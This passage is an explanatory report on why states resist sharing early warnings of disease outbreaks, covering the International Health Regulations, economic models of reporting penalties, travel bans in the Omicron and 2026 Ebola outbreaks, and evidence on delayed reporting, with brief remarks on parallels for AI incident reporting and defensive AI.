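# Why states resist shared early-warning systems and what that predicts for AI defense

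## What is a shared early-warning system, and what does it ask of a state?

In a shared early-warning system, states tell each other about signs of danger early enough to act on them. Governments run such systems for tsunamis, nuclear accidents, attacks on computer networks and outbreaks of disease. The disease system is the oldest and has the fullest record of how governments behave when they have bad news of their own to report.

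The International Health Regulations (IHR) require states to detect, report and respond to health threats that may cross borders. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, administers them. Unlike a treaty, the IHR take effect automatically for each state unless it objects by a deadline. They had 197 parties by December 2025.

Governments first met to coordinate against cholera at a sanitary conference in 1851. They wanted both protection from disease and open trade routes, and these aims conflicted. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* (Bates, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes the bargain that followed, which the legal scholar David Fidler has named the "classical regime". A state with an outbreak tells the others promptly, and the others limit the harm they do to its trade and travel. WHO's members merged the older conventions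 into one instrument in 1951 and renamed it the International Health Regulations (IHR) in 1969. Those rules covered only a handful of named diseases, and by 1981 only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003, the IHR did not require any government to report it. The 2005 revision replaced the list with a duty to report any event, whatever its cause, that might become an international emergency.

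Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)*, attributes the latest IHR amendments to the COVID-19 pandemic and to the United States, which started the process. States submitted more than 300 proposals and in June 2024 adopted a much smaller set, which took effect on 19 September 2025 except in the states that rejected it. The amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the IHR. They also make equity a guiding principle, direct WHO to work against barriers to vaccines and other health products, and create a mechanism to coordinate funding, but they don't create a new fund.

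Two small changes of wording matter more for early warning than most of the other changes. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) prints the old and new text together, and in both cases "may" becomes "should". A state that knows too little to judge an event should now keep WHO advised of it. When a state turns down WHO's help and the risk is grave enough, WHO should now tell other states what it knows. States rejected a bolder idea, an "early action alert" for events that call for WHO's advice but fall short of an international emergency.

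### The four demands

A state in a shared early-warning system may be asked to look for danger, report what it finds, hand over samples or data, and let outsiders check. A government may accept one of these requests and resist another, because each requires it to give up something different.

Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), a state must be able to detect illness or death above the expected level in every part of its territory, and must keep a national response running around the clock. It has five years to build this capacity, with a possible extension of two years and, in exceptional cases, two more. It must pay for laboratories, trained staff and sample transport every year, including the many years without an outbreak. Monitoring also exposes a government to a duty it could otherwise avoid, because it has to report an outbreak only if it finds one.

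A notification is a government's official report of an event to an international body. Sending one takes little effort, but it leads to trade, travel, tourism and political losses when importers, airlines, tourists and voters react. Together, these losses are the reporting penalty. Mexico incurred it in 2009, when it promptly reported a new influenza and 20 countries banned its pork.

A state that shares samples and data gives up control of them. Others can use a virus specimen or its genetic sequence to develop tests and vaccines, which the country that supplied it may later have to buy or go without. The IHR require fairly little sharing of this kind. After a notification, the state must keep sending WHO the details it has, such as laboratory results and numbers of cases and deaths. For specimens, it only has to make transport easier, subject to its own law. States have tried to settle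 the rest elsewhere. The 2011 PIP Framework links the sharing of pandemic flu viruses to a share in the benefits. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, leaves the rules for other pathogens to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing (PABS). WHO (2026) reported in July that states needed more talks to finish the annex.

Outside checks affect a state's authority most directly. A government that accepts them is no longer the only judge of what is happening in its territory, and visiting experts may notice things largely unrelated to the outbreak, such as a neglected hospital or the state of a war. Under the IHR, a state must answer WHO's questions but can decline a visiting team.

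### One outbreak, step by step

The Ebola outbreak that began in the northeastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in April 2026 triggered most of these procedures within a month.

The reporting lag is the time between the start or detection of an outbreak and its report to WHO or the public. It can be long even when no one hides anything. In the Ebola outbreak described by WHO (2026), the first known patient, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April. On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a busy mining area in Ituri province, where four health workers had died within four days. A response team investigated on 13 May. The provincial laboratory ran a standard Ebola test on 20 samples and found nothing. The national laboratory then examined more material and, on 15 May, confirmed Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus that had caused outbreaks in 2007 and 2012.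 WHO wrote of a "four-week detection gap", though the dates it gives are about three weeks apart. It blamed the gap on low suspicion among health workers and on other fevers circulating in the area, and noted that armed conflict hindered response teams and the transport of samples.

In principle, clinics report such an event to the district or province, which reports it to the capital, where officials must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. Each country communicates with WHO through its National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO must be able to reach at any hour.

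The officials apply a test set out in Annex 2 of the IHR. Four diseases skip it, because a single case is enough to require notification: smallpox, polio from the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. A second group must always go through the test, among them cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and the viral hemorrhagic fevers, which include Ebola. So must any other event of potential international concern, even if nobody yet knows the cause. The test consists of four questions:

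- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A state must notify WHO if it answers "yes" to at least two of the questions. An unidentified illness that kills four health workers in four days looks both serious and unusual, so the events in Mongbwalu arguably met that threshold ten days before a laboratory identified the virus. The last question is awkward because a government that expects other countries to punish it for an outbreak is closer to having a legal duty to report it.

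Once officials have assessed the event, the state has 24 hours to notify WHO. No deadline covers the time before that, from the first patient to an urgent report reaching the capital, which can take weeks. If officials have too little information to complete the test, the IHR's wording is that they "should", rather than "must", still keep WHO advised and consult it, even though they are not yet sure.

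News of an outbreak often comes out before the formal notification. When WHO published its first notice on the outbreak, the Congolese health ministry had already declared it publicly, but WHO was still following up with the focal points in Congo and Uganda on the official notification. Under the 2005 revision, WHO may use unofficial reports from media, doctors, travelers or other non-government sources. It must first share the report with the government concerned and try to verify it. That government has 24 hours to reply and provide whatever public health information is available.

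Neighboring states are another source of information. A state that finds an imported case should tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. On 15 May, the same day the virus was confirmed in Congo, Uganda confirmed it in a man who had come from Congo, entered a private hospital on 11 May and died three days later. If Congo's government had kept silent, the Ugandan laboratory result would have revealed the outbreak that day.

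WHO's Director-General consulted both governments and determined on 16 May that the outbreak was a "public health emergency of international concern", the main form of international alert. The outbreak did not meet the criteria for the new pandemic emergency. WHO's announcement, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), thanked the two countries' leaders for "their frankness in assessing the risk" to others.

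In return, a state that reports openly gets limits on how other states may respond. WHO advised all countries against closing borders or restricting travel and trade, but that advice is not binding. Under Article 43 of the IHR, a state may go further than WHO recommends if it relies on scientific principles and the available evidence, and if no reasonable alternative would restrict traffic less. If it turns back travelers or goods, or holds them for more than 24 hours, it must inform WHO within 48 hours, give its health reasons, and review the measure within three months. WHO may ask it to reconsider. The affected country may ask for talks, but the IHR provide no compensation for its losses in the meantime. Bates and colleagues conclude that states have rarely, if ever, kept the old bargain, and they find breaches on both sides.

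### What WHO can do about a silent government

WHO has more power over information than over governments. If a state refuses its offer to help assess an event, WHO can share what it knows with the other parties. It can also declare an emergency over the state's objection. If they fail to agree within 48 hours, the Director-General consults a committee of outside experts and then decides alone.

A state that reports early gets some protection from this. WHO may not make a notification generally available to other states until certain conditions are met, for instance that WHO has declared an emergency or confirmed international spread, or that the country lacks the means to contain the disease. Even then, WHO has to consult the government before releasing the information.

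WHO has little power beyond this. It cannot fine a government, send inspectors in without consent or order other countries to lift a trade ban. The IHR defines WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. Disputes between states go to negotiation, then to the Director-General if both sides agree, and to arbitration only where the states have accepted it. The United States and the European Union wanted the 2024 amendments to include a stronger way of dealing with non-compliance, but the amendments created a committee of all the parties that is "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and must work in a non-punitive manner.

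The main penalty for hiding an outbreak is being found out. A government that expects doctors, neighbors or journalists to reveal an outbreak within days has little to gain from silence, because it will suffer the trade losses anyway and be embarrassed as well. A government that expects the outbreak to die out unnoticed in a remote district has more reason to stay silent, and the IHR does little to change that.

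### Why warnings spread and defenses can stay at home

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A warning nearly fits this definition. Once the world knew about Bundibugyo virus in Ituri, a hospital in Kampala could use that knowledge without leaving less for an airport in Nairobi. A government could in principle share a warning only with its allies, as intelligence services do, but a health warning is of little use until it reaches nurses and border staff, which makes it public.

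Goods of this kind tend to be undersupplied, because whoever provides them bears the cost while others get most of the benefit. Congo had recorded 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 confirmed deaths by 6 October 2026, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). On 5 October, a patient who had traveled from Congo through Uganda died in Kenya. Every country on that route and beyond it stood to benefit from good surveillance in Congo, but Congo was the first to pay for it and to suffer any penalty for what it found.

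Vaccines and drugs work differently. A dose given to one person cannot be given to another, and the company or government that holds the stock can decide who gets it, which makes these goods what economists call excludable. A country can therefore contribute to everyone's safety by reporting early and sending samples, yet be among the last to get the vaccine that its samples made possible. No approved vaccine against Bundibugyo virus existed when the outbreak began, so there was none to withhold, but the country still shares its warning and the virus first and receives the defense later, if at all. The 2024 amendments change this only slightly. States promise to help each other obtain health products "subject to applicable law and available resources", which gives a government wide discretion to keep its stock at home.

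A state deciding whether to join such a system, or how candid to be inside it, must therefore weigh how much its warnings will harm it and whether it will have access to the defenses built on them. Both questions also arise with artificial intelligence, in three settings. AI that detects outbreaks by sifting news reports or laboratory data could raise an alarm before the government concerned has decided to. One country may control defensive AI that many others depend on, such as a model that finds software flaws so that engineers can fix them. And after an AI incident, in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, a government could have early, uncertain information that other states would badly want.

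## What does a state lose by reporting an outbreak first?

A government that finds an outbreak has to guess how others will react before it decides what to tell them. In *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, the economist Ramanan Laxminarayan and the legal scholar Anup Malani (2006) model this decision as a game. The players are a country that may have an outbreak, trading partners that may cut off trade with it, and WHO, which can send help but cannot stop the partners from doing so.

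### The choice to report

The country first decides how much to spend on looking for disease. Spending more makes it more likely to detect a small local outbreak, though each extra dollar adds less. If it detects one, it chooses whether to report it. Reporting brings medical help, which lowers the chance that the outbreak grows into a national epidemic, but it also brings trade and travel restrictions. Staying silent avoids the restrictions for a while, but an epidemic is too large to hide, so if the outbreak grows into one, the country suffers both the deaths and the restrictions.

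Let S be the reporting penalty and E the cost of a full epidemic as the government sees it. If outside help lowers the chance of an epidemic from a to b, the government reports when

S ≤ (a − b) × E

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an epidemic would cause a loss of 1,000 and that outside help cuts its probability from 30% to 10%. The help is worth 200, so the government reports if the penalty for reporting is 200 or less. A government that cares little about its people's welfare counts an epidemic as a smaller loss and is less likely to report. A country with good hospitals is also less likely to report, because outside help changes less there. A country that trades little would lose little trade whether or not it reported.

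The formula leaves out reputation. The US National Research Council's *Sustaining Global Surveillance and Response to Emerging Zoonotic Diseases* (2009) notes that some countries report outbreaks to be seen as reliable, citing the United States' willingness to report a single case of mad cow disease. Concern for reputation can also lead a country to stay silent, since an outbreak may make it look poor or badly run.

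Trading partners often act before they have a report. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007) give examples from bird flu in a revised version of their paper. Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries in 2005, and French shoppers cut their poultry consumption by 20% in 2006 before anyone had found the virus in France. In the model, penalties based on suspicion make countries more willing to report, because a silent country that already faces a probability λ of being shut out expects to lose λS by staying silent, and reporting adds only (1 − λ)S.

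Laxminarayan and Malani thought WHO could get most countries to reveal how risky they are by offering to audit their disease surveillance. Trading partners that cannot tell safe countries from dangerous ones treat them all as average, so countries safer than average would want an audit to prove it. The average risk among the unaudited countries would then be higher, and the next safest would want an audit too, until only the most dangerous held out. The argument depends on auditors rarely missing an outbreak and on WHO having the money to send them, which Laxminarayan and Malani doubted it had.

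Leaks have much the same effect as suspicion, because a country may be punished over an unofficial report whether or not it sends a notification. Many such reports are wrong. WHO's Western Pacific office followed up 40 bird flu rumors in early 2004 and found 31 false. The two authors saw some good even in false reports, since a country under false suspicion has a reason to let WHO in and clear its name.

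False alarms from a country's own tests do more harm. A false report still sets off restrictions, but the medical help it brings is useless because there is nobody to treat. The 2006 paper therefore urged health agencies to reduce false positives as well as missed cases. The same issue arises with AI detectors. The 2007 version warns that better tests could discourage reporting. More accurate tests make a report more believable, so trading partners respond to it more harshly and worry less about countries that stay silent. Both changes make silence more attractive, though Malani and Laxminarayan stress that better tests could instead increase reporting.

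### A worked example

The following illustration is simpler than either version of the model, and its numbers are invented. It has four quantities:

- S is the reporting penalty.
- B is the value of help that comes only with prompt reporting.
- q is the chance that a concealed outbreak is exposed.
- P is the extra cost of being caught.

A state that reports loses S and gains B. A state that conceals loses nothing if it gets away with it, and S + P if it does not, so its expected loss is q(S + P). Reporting is the better choice when

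B + qP > (1 − q)S

The left side is what a state gains by reporting, which is the help it receives and the avoided risk of being caught. The right side is the penalty it could expect to escape by staying silent. Solving for q gives a threshold of (S − B) / (S + P), and the state reports only if it thinks the chance of exposure is higher than that.

| Case | S | B | P | Threshold for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
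| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 30 | 0.62 |
| More help | 100 | 50 | 30 | 0.38 |
| Smaller penalty | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.38 |
| Harsher punishment | 100 | 20 | 108 | 0.38 |

Suppose a health minister believes the chance of a leak is one in two. At the starting point, where help is worth 20, the state loses 80 by reporting and an average of 65 by concealing, so the minister keeps quiet. If help is worth 50, the state loses only 50 by reporting, so the minister reports the outbreak.

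Punishment is weak by comparison. Adding 30 to B has the same effect as more than tripling P. Laxminarayan and Malani also doubted that anyone could make P large. WHO can tell that a country hid an outbreak only after the outbreak has become an epidemic. By then the country has already lost lives and trade, so a further sanction adds little.

The example assumes S is the same whether the government or a leak reveals the outbreak. In practice, a hidden outbreak has usually grown by the time it comes out, so the restrictions may be heavier. The decision depends on the minister's own estimate of q, which may be far too low.

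### The earlier choice of whether to look

A state that expects to conceal outbreaks has little reason to build systems to detect them. It will not get outside help, so a positive test is useful only if the government can act on it alone. The test also creates a risk of exposure, because it leaves a laboratory record and several people who know the result.

In the 2007 version of the model, a country that will not report outbreaks spends nothing on detecting them. This result assumes that the country cannot control an outbreak on its own. Malani and Laxminarayan accept in a footnote that a country with the means to do so would keep looking. Most governments have some doctors and some interest in protecting their citizens, so the realistic prediction is that those that will not report will look less, especially in remote districts where news of an outbreak is unlikely to leak.

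Paying for the laboratories does not fully solve the problem. In the 2006 version, each dollar that WHO gives for surveillance generally replaces a dollar the country would have spent, unless the subsidy is larger than the country's whole surveillance budget. If WHO demands access to the results in return, a country that wants to hide outbreaks will spend even less of its own money on finding them. The next section discusses a study of meningitis reporting in Africa, which offers some evidence of how far real governments behave this way.

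### How large the penalty is

When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbors immediately banned its food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, which Laxminarayan and Malani describe as far more than the epidemic's toll on health and productivity. After its early report of a new influenza in 2009, Mexico lost $2.3 billion in trade that spring alone, according to Catherine Worsnop's *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (2016). Neither figure isolates the effect of reporting, because some tourists would have stayed away however they heard of the outbreak, and Mexico's loss came during a world recession.

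The help on offer is usually small. The National Research Council judged the value of such help to be "often several orders of magnitude smaller than the cost of sanctions". If B is close to zero, the threshold in the worked example rises from 0.62 to 0.77, and a government would report out of self-interest only if it thought exposure very likely.

Part of the penalty is political. Officials may suppress reports because they fear for their careers, or because an outbreak draws attention to clinics and water systems that the government has neglected. Limits on trade bans would not remove either motive.

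### Which states impose barriers

On 26 April 2009 WHO declared the new H1N1 influenza an international emergency and recommended against any trade or travel restrictions. Worsnop recorded the responses of all 193 WHO member states and found that 47 imposed barriers anyway. Of these, 42 banned imports of live animals, pork or other meat, although people did not catch the disease from pork. A handful canceled flights, screened arrivals or, in Singapore's case, restricted visas for Mexicans.

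Worsnop suspected that governments imposed barriers so that nobody could later accuse them of doing nothing. She expected the temptation to be greatest where leaders depend on voters and the health system is too weak to cope if the disease arrives. To test this, she combined a standard democracy score, from −10 to 10, with a rough measure of health capacity: whether a country could diagnose influenza A, the type that includes H1N1. Eighty-six states could and 107 could not.

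Capacity mattered only in fairly democratic states, those with a score of at least 4. El Salvador and Colombia both scored 7, but in her statistical model El Salvador, with weak capacity, has a 38% chance of imposing barriers, and Colombia, with stronger capacity, has a 10% chance. At that level of democracy, states with weak capacity were also about five times as likely to impose barriers on any given day. Most of the bans targeted the United States, and dependence on US trade did not deter governments from imposing them.

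Jordan's motive is unusually clear. It announced a ban on fresh American pork, but the little American pork it imported was all frozen or heat-treated, which the ban did not cover. An agriculture ministry official called the ban a precaution taken because of public pressure and fear. Colombia considered a ban but dropped it after its own pork industry objected. For most of the other states, the motive is inferred from the statistics. Still, the pattern suggests that a reporting country's penalty depends heavily on other countries' domestic politics, which it cannot influence.

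### When they impose them

In the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014, more than four months passed between Guinea's first report in March and WHO's emergency declaration on 8 August, which made it possible to test when states reacted. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, found that 44 of 194 states imposed barriers that WHO had advised against. Only Gambia and Bahrain did so before the declaration, and almost half of the 44 did so in the two weeks after it. The number of cases and deaths did not predict when states acted, and the two-week surge remained after she controlled for the volume of news coverage.

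Worsnop concluded that the declaration itself provoked barriers. It signals to governments and voters that an outbreak is serious, and WHO issues it with advice to leave borders open. Governments can impose barriers anyway because they face almost no penalty for ignoring the advice. WHO may publicly name states that impose excessive barriers, but it did not do so in 2009 or 2014. It counted 47 such states during the Ebola outbreak and told Worsnop that it did not plan to publish the list.

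The timing does not prove that the declaration caused the barriers. Spain received its first Ebola patient the day before the declaration, and a second wave of barriers followed the first infection inside the United States in October. Worsnop accepts that several events can trigger barriers. She also checked whether rich countries' fears lay behind both the declaration and the barriers. She found that African states were more likely than others to impose barriers in those two weeks, but rich countries were not.

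The pattern recurred on a larger scale during COVID-19. Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*, found that every party to the IHR had gone against WHO's border advice by the end of March 2020. The number of states imposing their first restrictions peaked in the days after WHO declared an emergency on 30 January and again after it called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. Officials sometimes had good advice. Eaton and Humphreys (2020), in *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response*, describe how Seif Al-Abri, who directed disease surveillance in Oman, told a government committee on 3 February that WHO opposed travel restrictions. Half an hour after he left the meeting, he learned that Oman would suspend flights to and from China.

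All states would be safer if each could promise to keep its borders open to a country that reports an outbreak. The promise is hard to believe because a government that makes it before an outbreak will face frightened voters once one begins.

### South Africa and Omicron

In November 2021, scientists in South Africa and Botswana noticed a heavily mutated form of the COVID-19 virus. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. That evening, Britain said it would suspend flights from South Africa and five nearby countries. On 26 November, WHO named the variant Omicron, and the United States announced a ban on most foreign travelers from eight southern African states, some of which had not found any cases. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing.

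Omicron had already reached the Netherlands when South Africa announced it. The Dutch public health institute later found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November. Britain lifted its travel restrictions in mid-December, when Omicron was spreading widely at home, and the United States lifted its own at the end of the month.

In the worked example's terms, S was large and B was close to zero. But q was high because laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had sequenced the same variant, so silence would have gained South Africa a few days at most. The bans may have mattered more to other governments that were watching, particularly those with few nearby laboratories that could expose an outbreak they hid.

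### Ebola in 2026

The 2026 outbreak in Congo led to the same dispute. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, CDC (2026), said that Congo and Uganda had reported the outbreak to it as soon as they had confirmed cases. A day later the United States announced an entry ban on most foreigners coming from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan. The ban penalized South Sudan on suspicion alone, since it had yet to record a case. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises* that 15 countries had some form of restriction in place by 28 May.

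Private companies also cut travel in response to government restrictions. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) reports that the Dutch airline KLM canceled its flights to Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, because some countries restricted entry for anyone who had recently passed through it, including the airline's own crew. The United States urged European governments to follow its lead, but the European Union declined to add border measures, saying there was no evidence that it needed them.

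Uganda controlled its part of the outbreak quickly. In July Jean Kaseya, head of the African Union's health agency, wrote that Uganda had found no new case since 21 June and had finished following up all 836 known contacts (*Africa CDC calls for urgent review of United States Ebola-related entry restrictions*, 2026). By mid-October Uganda was officially free of Ebola, yet its opposition leader was asking in parliament why Ugandans still faced travel bans. A government whip pointed to continuing transmission in neighboring Congo, according to allAfrica's *Ssenyonyi Seeks Answers Over Travel Restrictions On Ugandans After Ebola Outbreak* (2026).

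This makes Uganda a weak example for the claim that restrictions punish honesty. If other countries would have shut it out anyway because of its location, its own report did it less harm than it seems, and under the model it had little reason to hide anything. Still, the bans did not reward Uganda for openness or success. In May, WHO's Director-General warned that travel bans could discourage transparent reporting (Anadolu Agency, *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*, 2026). It is not yet known whether they have done so in this outbreak.

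Uganda also imposed restrictions on others. In May it limited movement across its border with Congo, leaving trucks of perishable food waiting for days. In October, after a traveler who had left Uganda tested positive in Nigeria, it barred people who had been in Congo from transiting through Uganda. allAfrica's *Uganda Restricts Transit for Travellers From DR Congo* (2026) adds that the traveler apparently had no symptoms when she left.

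### Do restrictions buy time?

That last case supports governments that close borders. Airport screening cannot catch an infected person who still feels well, but a travel ban might keep them out. Even a short delay could give hospitals time to train staff and laboratories time to prepare tests. Laxminarayan and Malani themselves point out that travel restrictions can slow the spread of disease. In the 2007 model, trading partners that gave more weight to the harm restrictions do would impose fewer of them, and expected deaths after a report would rise. That result assumes that restrictions work and that countries report regardless.

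The best-known estimate for COVID-19 comes from Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues in *Science* in 2020. They modeled the closure of Wuhan, where the pandemic began, and found that it delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days but reduced cases carried to other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. They also found that cutting travel to and from China by 90% would do little to change the course of the epidemic unless countries also reduced transmission at home. New Zealand, which did both, closed its border to nearly all foreigners in March 2020, quarantined returning citizens and avoided widespread infection until most adults were vaccinated.

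Restrictions can therefore delay a virus by days or weeks, and occasionally much longer, if they come before it has spread and governments use the time. Many of the restrictions Worsnop counted do not fit that description. A ban on pork could not delay an influenza that spread between people, and the bans on travel from southern Africa came after Omicron had reached Europe. Unlike these bans, New Zealand's closure applied to arrivals from almost everywhere, so a country did not bring it on itself by reporting an outbreak.

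A travel ban on the reporting country is most useful when the report comes early, before travelers have carried the disease elsewhere, so a government that reports quickly strengthens the medical case for a ban.

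## Do governments report late because they cannot detect or because they will not tell?

The reporting penalty gives governments a reason to stay silent, but a late report does not prove that a government withheld information. Often nobody in the capital knew there was an outbreak. In a typical outbreak, lack of capacity seems to cause more of the delay than unwillingness to report, because most of the time passes before anyone recognizes the disease. Unwillingness matters most when a report would bring a heavy penalty and silence would not arouse suspicion. It often starts in a hospital, town or province rather than in the national government.

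The two causes are hard to separate. A government that would rather not find outbreaks can underfund its laboratories, as the model in the previous section predicts, and to outsiders this looks like poverty.

### Outbreaks that nobody recognized

Congo's 2026 Ebola outbreak is a fairly clear case of a government reporting late because it could not detect the disease. The first known patient fell ill about three weeks before a laboratory identified the virus. In August, however, WHO's regional director for Africa said that genetic sequencing pointed to a start in February, according to ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026), which would make the lag closer to three months. Sequencing can date an outbreak because viruses mutate at a roughly steady rate, so researchers can compare patients' samples to estimate when their common ancestor was circulating.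 Health workers had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid, and the first laboratory tests were for the wrong type of Ebola. allAfrica's *Congo-Brazzaville* (2026) adds that the exact start is still in dispute and criticizes the authorities' response, but the health ministry declared the outbreak the same day the national laboratory identified the virus.

In *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, the epidemiologist Jennifer Nuzzo (2026) points out that researchers had known about Bundibugyo virus for nearly two decades and that diagnostic tests for it existed. She writes that the world had no dependable way of getting those tests into use where the virus appeared. She recommends tests that cover whole families of viruses, so that laboratories do not have to guess the right species first.

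The West African Ebola epidemic began similarly. The first person caught the virus in December 2013, but Guinea did not declare an outbreak until March 2014, because doctors had not diagnosed the early cases. By the time control measures started, the disease had reached the capital, Conakry.

### How long discovery and disclosure take

In *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016) estimated when each of 347 outbreaks publicized by WHO began, when someone discovered it and when the public first heard of it. The median time after an outbreak began was 20 days to discovery, 32 days to the first public report and 49 days to WHO's own report.

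Discovery also improved faster than public communication. For an outbreak that nobody had yet discovered, the chance of discovery on any given day rose by about 5.5% with each later year, compared with 2.5% for public communication. After June 2007, when the revised IHR took effect, discovery was significantly faster than before, but public communication was not. The IHR may not explain much of the improvement, since the before-and-after difference was even larger with 2005 as the dividing line. Progress slowed after 2010.

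This is roughly what one would expect if the internet and better laboratories had made outbreaks easier to find without making governments much keener to announce them. Kluberg and colleagues also grouped the outbreaks by how democratic the country was, and saw no noteworthy trend in either delay. Subtracting one median from the other gives a more suggestive picture:

| Democracy score (−10 to 10) | Median days to discovery | Median days to public communication | Difference |
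|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| 1 to 7 | 23.5 | 32 | 8.5 |
| −2 to 0 | 35 | 47 | 12 |
| −10 to −3 | 10 | 32.5 | 22.5 |

The least democratic countries discovered outbreaks soonest but took longest to make them public afterward. Poor laboratories alone would not produce that pattern.

This subtraction is crude because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, and both estimates are uncertain. The 10-day figure could plausibly be anything from 4 to 22. "Discovery" could also mean a patient's first visit to a doctor, long before any official knew. Some of the gap is time spent waiting for test results, so a government can have a long gap without hiding anything. For avian flu and H1N1, Tsai and colleagues (2013) found that the gap between unofficial and official reports was associated with a country's civil liberties and level of development.

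Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, compared the two explanations using data on how promptly outbreaks were reported from 1996 to 2014. She found evidence that unwillingness, and not only inability, leads to delay. She concluded that better surveillance is critical but may not be enough to shorten reporting lags unless governments also face less economic and political harm from reporting.

Data on reporting times leave out both the outbreaks that governments successfully hid and those that died out before anyone noticed them, because an outbreak that was never reported has no reporting time. Concealment and failure to detect may therefore each account for more missing reports than these studies can measure, and nobody knows which is undercounted more.

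Slow detection seems to do more damage than slow reporting, at least in Uganda. Resolve to Save Lives (2025), a health organization, and its partners analyzed 84 outbreaks that occurred there between 2017 and 2022. Outbreaks that took longer to detect lasted longer and had more cases and deaths. Outbreaks that took longer to report to the health authorities after detection had fewer cases and deaths, probably because people report severe outbreaks more quickly. The analysis covers reporting within a country that is fairly open about its outbreaks, so the findings may not hold for a government that hides a known epidemic from its neighbors.

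### Meningitis reports before and after a reward

Training staff and equipping laboratories takes years, so if reporting changes soon after the rewards and penalties for it change, incentives are a more likely cause than capacity. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) looked for such changes in 54 African countries' reports of meningococcal meningitis, a dangerous bacterial infection of the lining of the brain and spinal cord.

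In 1987 meningitis broke out during the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, and from 1988 Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost $55, more than many travelers could afford, and Saudi officials reportedly focused on people from countries where the disease was common. A government that reported meningitis therefore risked making the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens.

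After a large epidemic struck sub-Saharan Africa in 1996, WHO set up a group to supply subsidized vaccine. To receive it, a country had to show that weekly cases in the affected districts had passed an epidemic threshold. This gave governments a reason to report outbreaks, and the group distributed close to 30 million doses.

The researchers recorded whether each country reported any meningitis cases in each year from 1980 to 2002. They scored a country +1 in a year when it started reporting cases, −1 when it stopped and 0 when nothing changed. The average of these scores is the yearly change in the share of countries reporting. The researchers compared this trend under each policy with the trend before 1988, leaving out 1988 and 1996 because the policies began partway through those years. They did the same for measles, which neither policy covered.

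| Change in trend, percentage points a year | Meningitis | Measles | Meningitis relative to measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the pilgrim rule (1989–1995) | −5.0 | −1.6 | −3.4 |
| After the vaccine reward (1997–2002) | +6.2 | −0.4 | +6.6 |

In a group of 54 countries, a fall of 5.0 percentage points a year means that two or three more countries stopped reporting each year, which would add up to about 19 over seven years.

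The measles column controls for anything that affected disease reporting in general, such as a war or a cut in health budgets. Measles reporting also fell slightly after 1988, though the decline was not statistically significant. Subtracting that decline removes about a third of the apparent effect of the pilgrim rule, and the rest is significant only at the 10% level. The estimated effect of the vaccine reward becomes slightly larger after the same adjustment. The study is therefore better evidence that rewards encourage reporting than that penalties discourage it.

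Reporting changed most in countries outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 African countries with a history of epidemics. Between 1966 and 1979, belt countries had reported about four and a half times as many cases on average as countries outside it. In the terms of the reporting model, belt countries were already under suspicion, so they had little to gain by not reporting. If one of them had reported no cases, the Saudi authorities would hardly have believed it. A country with only a few cases in most years could stop reporting and look healthy. This would also explain why the total number of reported cases did not fall significantly after 1988, even though fewer countries reported any.

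Laxminarayan and colleagues do not think the pilgrim rule reduced the disease itself by getting more people vaccinated. If it had, reporting should have dropped in the worst-affected countries too, but it dropped much less there. The vaccine program should have led to fewer outbreaks, yet more countries reported them. That increase is harder to attribute to the vaccine reward because WHO introduced a standard method of reporting meningitis at the same time. But better procedures should have helped most inside the belt, where WHO concentrated its effort, and the increase was larger outside it.

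In another check, the pilgrim rule had a larger estimated effect in Muslim countries than in non-Muslim ones, as one would expect. This check is less convincing because the non-Muslim group has only 120 yearly observations, which works out to six countries.

The three researchers caution that this kind of study cannot prove causation, since something they did not measure may have changed at the same time. Their data are yearly totals, which show whether a country reported but not how fast. The data also cannot separate willingness to report from effort to detect. A health ministry that can get vaccine has more reason both to send someone to count cases at a remote clinic and to pass on the count. A supply of vaccine may therefore have improved both detection and willingness to report, which would make it a better investment than laboratory equipment alone.

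### Pressure below the national government

A nurse, a hospital director and a provincial office may each decide whether to pass on news of an outbreak before the national government learns of it. For *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists (specialists who investigate outbreaks on the ground) in 19 countries and territories, and interviewed 16 of them.

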